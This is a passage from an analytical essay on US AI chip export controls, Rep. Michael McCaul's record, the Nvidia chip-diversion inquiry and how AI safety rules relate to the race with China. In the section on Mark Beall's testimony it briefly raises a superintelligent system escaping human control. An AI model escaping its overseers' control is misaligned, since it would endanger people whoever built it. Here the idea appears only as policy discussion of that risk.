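Compute also matters because an army or a factory owner needs chips to run a model every day after it is trained. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but that America's larger stock of chips would still give it an advantage in transforming its economy. Judging by Epoch AI's three-month gap that October, the first prediction was slightly premature. The second is a good reason to think that comparing the best models understates America's position.

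### What a narrow gap says about export controls

McCaul rightly treats the narrow lead as a reason for urgency. If China is three to five months behind, a single bad decision about chip sales could matter. But the narrow lead also casts doubt on his claim that withholding technology works, since Chinese companies are still close behind after four years of chip controls.

Supporters of the controls reply that critics are looking at the wrong gap, because export controls act on chips, where China is far behind. Somala and Bye attribute much of Huawei's weakness to restrictions on the machines that print the densest circuits, which China probably won't be able to make until after 2030. Feith calls the smuggling and the complaints from Chinese executives "signs of a policy that is biting". Seven months before the war game, McCaul's colleague Moolenaar made the same case in a House Select Committee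 on China press release, *Moolenaar* (2025), which announced that the United States was winning the AI race, as measured by total computing power, and credited export controls.

This is good evidence that the controls have had some effect, but it is a weaker defence of McCaul, who has promised more than a shortage of chips. He said that cutting off technology could "stop the CCP's progress", and Chinese models have plainly kept improving. To show that the controls have slowed that progress, he would need to know how good Chinese models would be without them. They might be level with American ones, or ahead. Chinese developers' complaints suggest that the controls have hindered them, but nobody can tell from test scores by how much.

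The reports about Kimi K3 support McCaul's usual answer, that the controls leak. Besides restricting remote access, the American side has begun cracking down on distillation, and Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. If they do, McCaul will have much better evidence than he had in July that withholding technology works. Efficient engineering will look like the better explanation for China's small lag if its companies stay three months behind even after the leaks close.

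## From the race argument to export controls, and the place of AI safety rules

Within a year of the October 2022 chip rules, McCaul was blaming leaks for China's progress. In 2023, as the heads of American chip companies prepared to visit Washington to argue for weaker controls, he said he supported the rules but wanted BIS to update them. "The White House must put national security ahead of commercial interests," he said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Statement Ahead of Chip CEOs Efforts to Stop U.S. Export Controls*. This ranking follows from the race argument, since if AI determines which country leads the world, staying ahead matters more than a company's lost sales.

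### The letter of October 2023

On October 6, 2023, McCaul and Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC had recently made advances that Biden's commerce secretary called "deeply disturbing". McCaul and Gallagher blamed "the bureaucracy that writes policies, adjudicates licenses, and identifies technology" rather than export controls themselves (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *McCaul, Gallagher Urge White House to Rectify Commerce's Export Control Failures*, 2023). They meant BIS, which in their view listened to the companies it regulates more than to Congress.

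They wanted BIS to tighten the 2022 rules and to require a licence before anyone rented cloud computing to Chinese companies. They also wanted sanctions that would cut SMIC and Huawei off from American technology and the US financial system.

Their last demand concerned the Unverified List, which names foreign buyers that BIS has been unable to check. Under a BIS rule, a company moves to the stricter Entity List if the check does not happen within 60 days. In August 2023 BIS instead removed 27 organisations from the Unverified List, after they had spent an average of 728 days on it. Several of them supplied the PLA, according to the letter. This is the letter's best evidence because it compares BIS's conduct with BIS's own rule.

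BIS tightened the chip rules later that month. McCaul welcomed the change and asked for "continued vigilance" against workarounds, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The Commerce Department took three years to act on the cloud demand. On November 16, 2026, it issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies and other restricted organisations from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026). Chinese companies had exploited the gap in the meantime, so McCaul had identified a real problem early.

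### The ENFORCE Act

Unlike a chip, which must be physically shipped, a trained AI model is a file that a company can send abroad in minutes. In his May 2024 speech, McCaul said that BIS could stop exports of advanced chips but "lacks the clear legal authority to control the export of AI systems". His bill would have added that authority to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law under which BIS operates.

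According to McCaul's account, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, BIS could have controlled exports of closed AI systems, whose developers keep the trained parameters private, and restricted American AI companies from working with the CCP. The second power matters because companies can share know-how abroad without exporting a model or chip. It might have covered the technical help that Nvidia gave DeepSeek.

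McCaul promised that the bill would not affect open-source models. This reassured people who feared for American research, and it was practical, since nobody can take back a model that anyone could download. Oddly, though, a developer would need a licence to sell a powerful model to one Chinese company but not to give the same model to the whole world, including China. The exemption matters less now that the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

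The committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3. McCaul also cited "a recent industry poll" in which 64 percent of respondents supported its key provisions. He did not name the pollster or give the wording of the question, so the committee vote is much better evidence of support. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. In December 2026 McCaul said it had failed to pass the Senate as part of the annual defence bill, according to ChinaTechNews' *Republicans Press for Answers on China, Nvidia and National Security* (2026).

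BIS meanwhile acted as if it already had the power. In January 2025, just before Biden left office, it used existing law to issue a rule that controlled the parameters of the most advanced closed models but not those of open ones, much as McCaul had proposed. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply, and no court decided whether BIS had the authority. McCaul's word "clear" was therefore accurate, since his bill would have settled a legal doubt. That would have been useful, but the doubt was less dramatic than the dangerous "loophole" he described.

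The bill is also in tension with the 2023 letter, in which McCaul and Gallagher wrote that BIS did not understand technology "at all" and lacked the will to act. Seven months later, McCaul proposed giving BIS more power without requiring the agency to use it.

### Trump and the H200

When President Trump allowed the H200 sales to China in December 2025, he said the US government would take 25 percent of the revenue. BIS published the other conditions in January 2026. They banned military use, required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, and limited sales to China to half the number sold to American customers. Nvidia also had to show that American buyers would still have enough chips.

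The next day McCaul told a Foreign Affairs Committee hearing, "You cannot sell military-grade AI technology to China." He did not mention the H200, as BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers* noted. In 2023 he had accused Biden's BIS, by name, of pushing the country towards a national security crisis. Under a Republican president, he condemned sales of "military-grade" technology without saying whether that included the H200.

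Other Republicans were just as careful. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, warned that China would probably overtake the United States if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely, but then defended the new conditions against Democratic criticism, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*. The witnesses criticized the rule more directly. Jon Finer, a deputy national security adviser under Biden, said it relied on Chinese buyers to tell the truth about their customers. Pottinger thought the ban on military use would be "very, very difficult, if not impossible, to enforce". McCaul had made much the same argument about military-civil fusion for years, so he had strong reason, on his own principles, to oppose the rule openly.

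Mast later became less trusting. In November 2026 he published licence records showing that companies had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences. It was not clear how many of the chips had reached China, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

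The records complicate McCaul's usual explanation that the controls leak, because BIS approved these 879,000 chips on purpose. Smuggled chips, by contrast, get through because enforcement fails, and better-funded inspectors might stop some of them.

### The Nvidia inquiry

By then Congress was also investigating whether chips that Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, had reached China. In late November some of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips were found in a data centre in Shanghai. Jensen Huang had left as Nvidia's chief executive earlier that month, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump intervened. McCaul said the president was probably thinking of the economy but that "what he did was a national security risk", according to ABC News' *'I don't think it was'* (2026). He had become much more willing to criticise Trump than he had been in January.

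On December 1 two House committees questioned Huang behind closed doors for about 12 hours. Afterwards McCaul called Nvidia's chip sales to China "borderline treason and espionage". KPRC AM 950's *McCaul Calls Chip Sales To China Borderline Treason* (2026), which draws on a report in The Hill, adds that he thought the big issue was "how much damage was in fact done" by sales worth tens of billions of dollars. In a television interview two days later, he said the sales had involved a company that existed only on paper and was run by a suspected Chinese intelligence asset.

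Huang told the House committees that Nvidia had obeyed all export control laws and had not knowingly diverted chips to China (Associated Press, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated*, 2026). He also wrote that Megaspeed had not diverted any "to the best of my knowledge", and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing (Stanciuc, *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'*, 2026). On December 3 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He promised senators that Nvidia would "get to the bottom of" the matter (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

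"Treason" is the wrong word on the public evidence. The US Constitution limits it to making war on the United States or helping its enemies, and the country is not at war with China. BIS also licensed some of the sales, and it is odd to call those borderline treason. A serious charge would have to rest on the diverted chips and what Nvidia knew about them. McCaul's question about the damage is a better one, but there is not yet enough public evidence to answer it.

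He also said that the ENFORCE Act would have stopped much of this. That is hard to believe, because the bill extended BIS's authority to AI systems, while the inquiry concerns chips. Smuggling chips was already illegal, and McCaul said in 2024 that BIS could already stop chip exports. ChinaTechNews reports that he agreed with the interviewer, Margaret Brennan, that enforcing any new law would still depend on the president. He expects the affair to create momentum for export-control legislation, but he will leave office before the next Congress can pass it.

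### Huang's market argument

Huang also argues more generally that under the controls, Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips. Chinese programmers will then write their software for Huawei's chips, he says, and eventually Huawei will compete with Nvidia around the world. The White House has used a version of this argument. David Sacks, its AI adviser, said that selling advanced chips to China discourages Huawei and others from redoubling their efforts to catch up. Pottinger called that idea a "fantasy".

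Pottinger has the stronger argument for now. Huawei already has more willing customers than it can supply. Feith cites Chinese AI companies' complaints about chip shortages, and they would have less reason to complain if Huawei could make up the shortfall.

Beijing also protects Huawei's market independently of US export controls. Nextgov reports that in the week BIS published the H200 rule, Chinese customs officials told agents that the chips could not enter the country, and the government told technology companies to buy them only when absolutely necessary. Beijing is therefore unlikely to give up on building its own chip industry just because Nvidia is selling again.

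Huang's argument is more persuasive over a longer period. Once Huawei can make enough good chips, years of Chinese software written for them could make them attractive abroad, and the controls would have contributed to that. This matters more the longer the race lasts. McCaul counts China's lag in months, so he has good reason to accept a stronger Huawei in the 2030s in return for a weaker one today. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, has less reason to accept this.

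Moolenaar has proposed a compromise in which the United States would sell China chips only marginally better than those China can mass-produce, and would aim to hold China's total AI compute to 10 percent of America's, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*. But China is already at about 14 or 11 percent, based on the estimates that America leads by seven to one or nine to one. Taken literally, the cap would rule out most sales until America's stock had grown, which makes the proposal closer to McCaul's position than it first appears.

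### McCaul's record on AI safety rules

Export controls restrict who can get the technology, while safety rules such as required testing, incident reporting and limits on development address what it does, whoever builds it. For example, export controls don't address the safety problem of an American model helping an American criminal attack a hospital.

McCaul's 2023 letter and 2024 speech do not mention testing requirements, state AI laws, superintelligence or talks with China about AI. Both were about exports, so the omissions are not evidence that he opposes any of these things.

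In 2023 McCaul helped introduce the CREATE AI Act, a bipartisan bill to give university researchers the computing power and data they need to study AI. Its aims included safe and trustworthy AI, but it put no duties on companies. In May 2025 he voted for the House version of Trump's budget bill, which would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that moratorium. Nearly every House Republican voted for the bill, mostly because of taxes and spending, so McCaul's vote shows only that the moratorium was not enough to make him oppose the bill.

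McCaul said in the 2024 speech that the winner will be "whoever sets the rules on its application", which could support safety rules. He had just said that AI could safeguard democracy or serve "surveillance and oppression", so he seems to have meant rules about how people may use AI. That gives him a reason to want American rules, since a country with none of its own has little to offer others as a model. But he went straight on to discuss BIS and its licences, and the only rules he proposed were about who may have the technology.

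If a country wins by setting the rules, it is also unclear whether McCaul would see rules that Washington and Beijing wrote together as a shared gain or a concession.

### Beall's two races

In June 2025, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, offered the House Select Committee on China a way to accept both ideas. "We're not in one AI race with China – we're in two," he said in testimony published by the U.S. House of Representatives. The first is the race McCaul describes, for economic, military and geopolitical advantage. Beall described the second, towards superintelligence, as "humanity against time and our own creation". China and the United States could both lose the second race, because a system that escaped human control would be dangerous whoever had built it.

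Beall wanted the United States to protect its technology from Chinese theft and purchase, and to promote it by building and deploying faster. McCaul would agree with all of that. But Beall also wanted the country to prepare for superintelligence through a "narrow bilateral dialogue" with China and perhaps a treaty, if each side could verify what the other was doing. Both men draw on the history of nuclear weapons, McCaul on the Manhattan Project, when the aim was to get the bomb first, and Beall on the Cuban missile crisis, when two countries that already had it stepped back from war.

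At the same hearing, Representative Dusty Johnson said that safety and speed seemed to be "conflicting values". Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* reports that Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, worried more that America would tie itself "in knots" over the risks, and suspected that China was having no such debate. He was wrong about China, which has required security assessments of public chatbots since 2023, although largely to control political content. Beall and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that modest federal rules now would prevent much harsher ones after an accident. Beall gave the example of nuclear power, which he said America lacks today largely because regulators overreacted.

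Safety rules do conflict to some extent with staying ahead of China, and the extent depends on the size of the lead. If a law made every American developer spend six weeks testing a new frontier model before release, the tests would use up about half of a three-month lead but only about a sixth of a nine-month lead. Export controls that lengthen the lead would therefore reduce the share lost to safety rules, which gives someone who worries mainly about safety a reason to support McCaul's chip policy.

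Safety rules could also help export controls. A law requiring AI companies to guard their models against theft would also protect those models from Chinese spies. To use the ENFORCE Act sensibly, BIS would have needed to know which models were dangerous. That would have required testing whether a model could, for example, plan a cyberattack or help design a weapon, and safety researchers already run such tests.

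The policies conflict when the lead becomes an end in itself. McCaul wants a "decisive" lead but has not said how large that is, so he may never think America can slow down. Chip controls may also make Beijing less willing to talk, though they have not made talks impossible. In November 2024, two years after the first big set of controls, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
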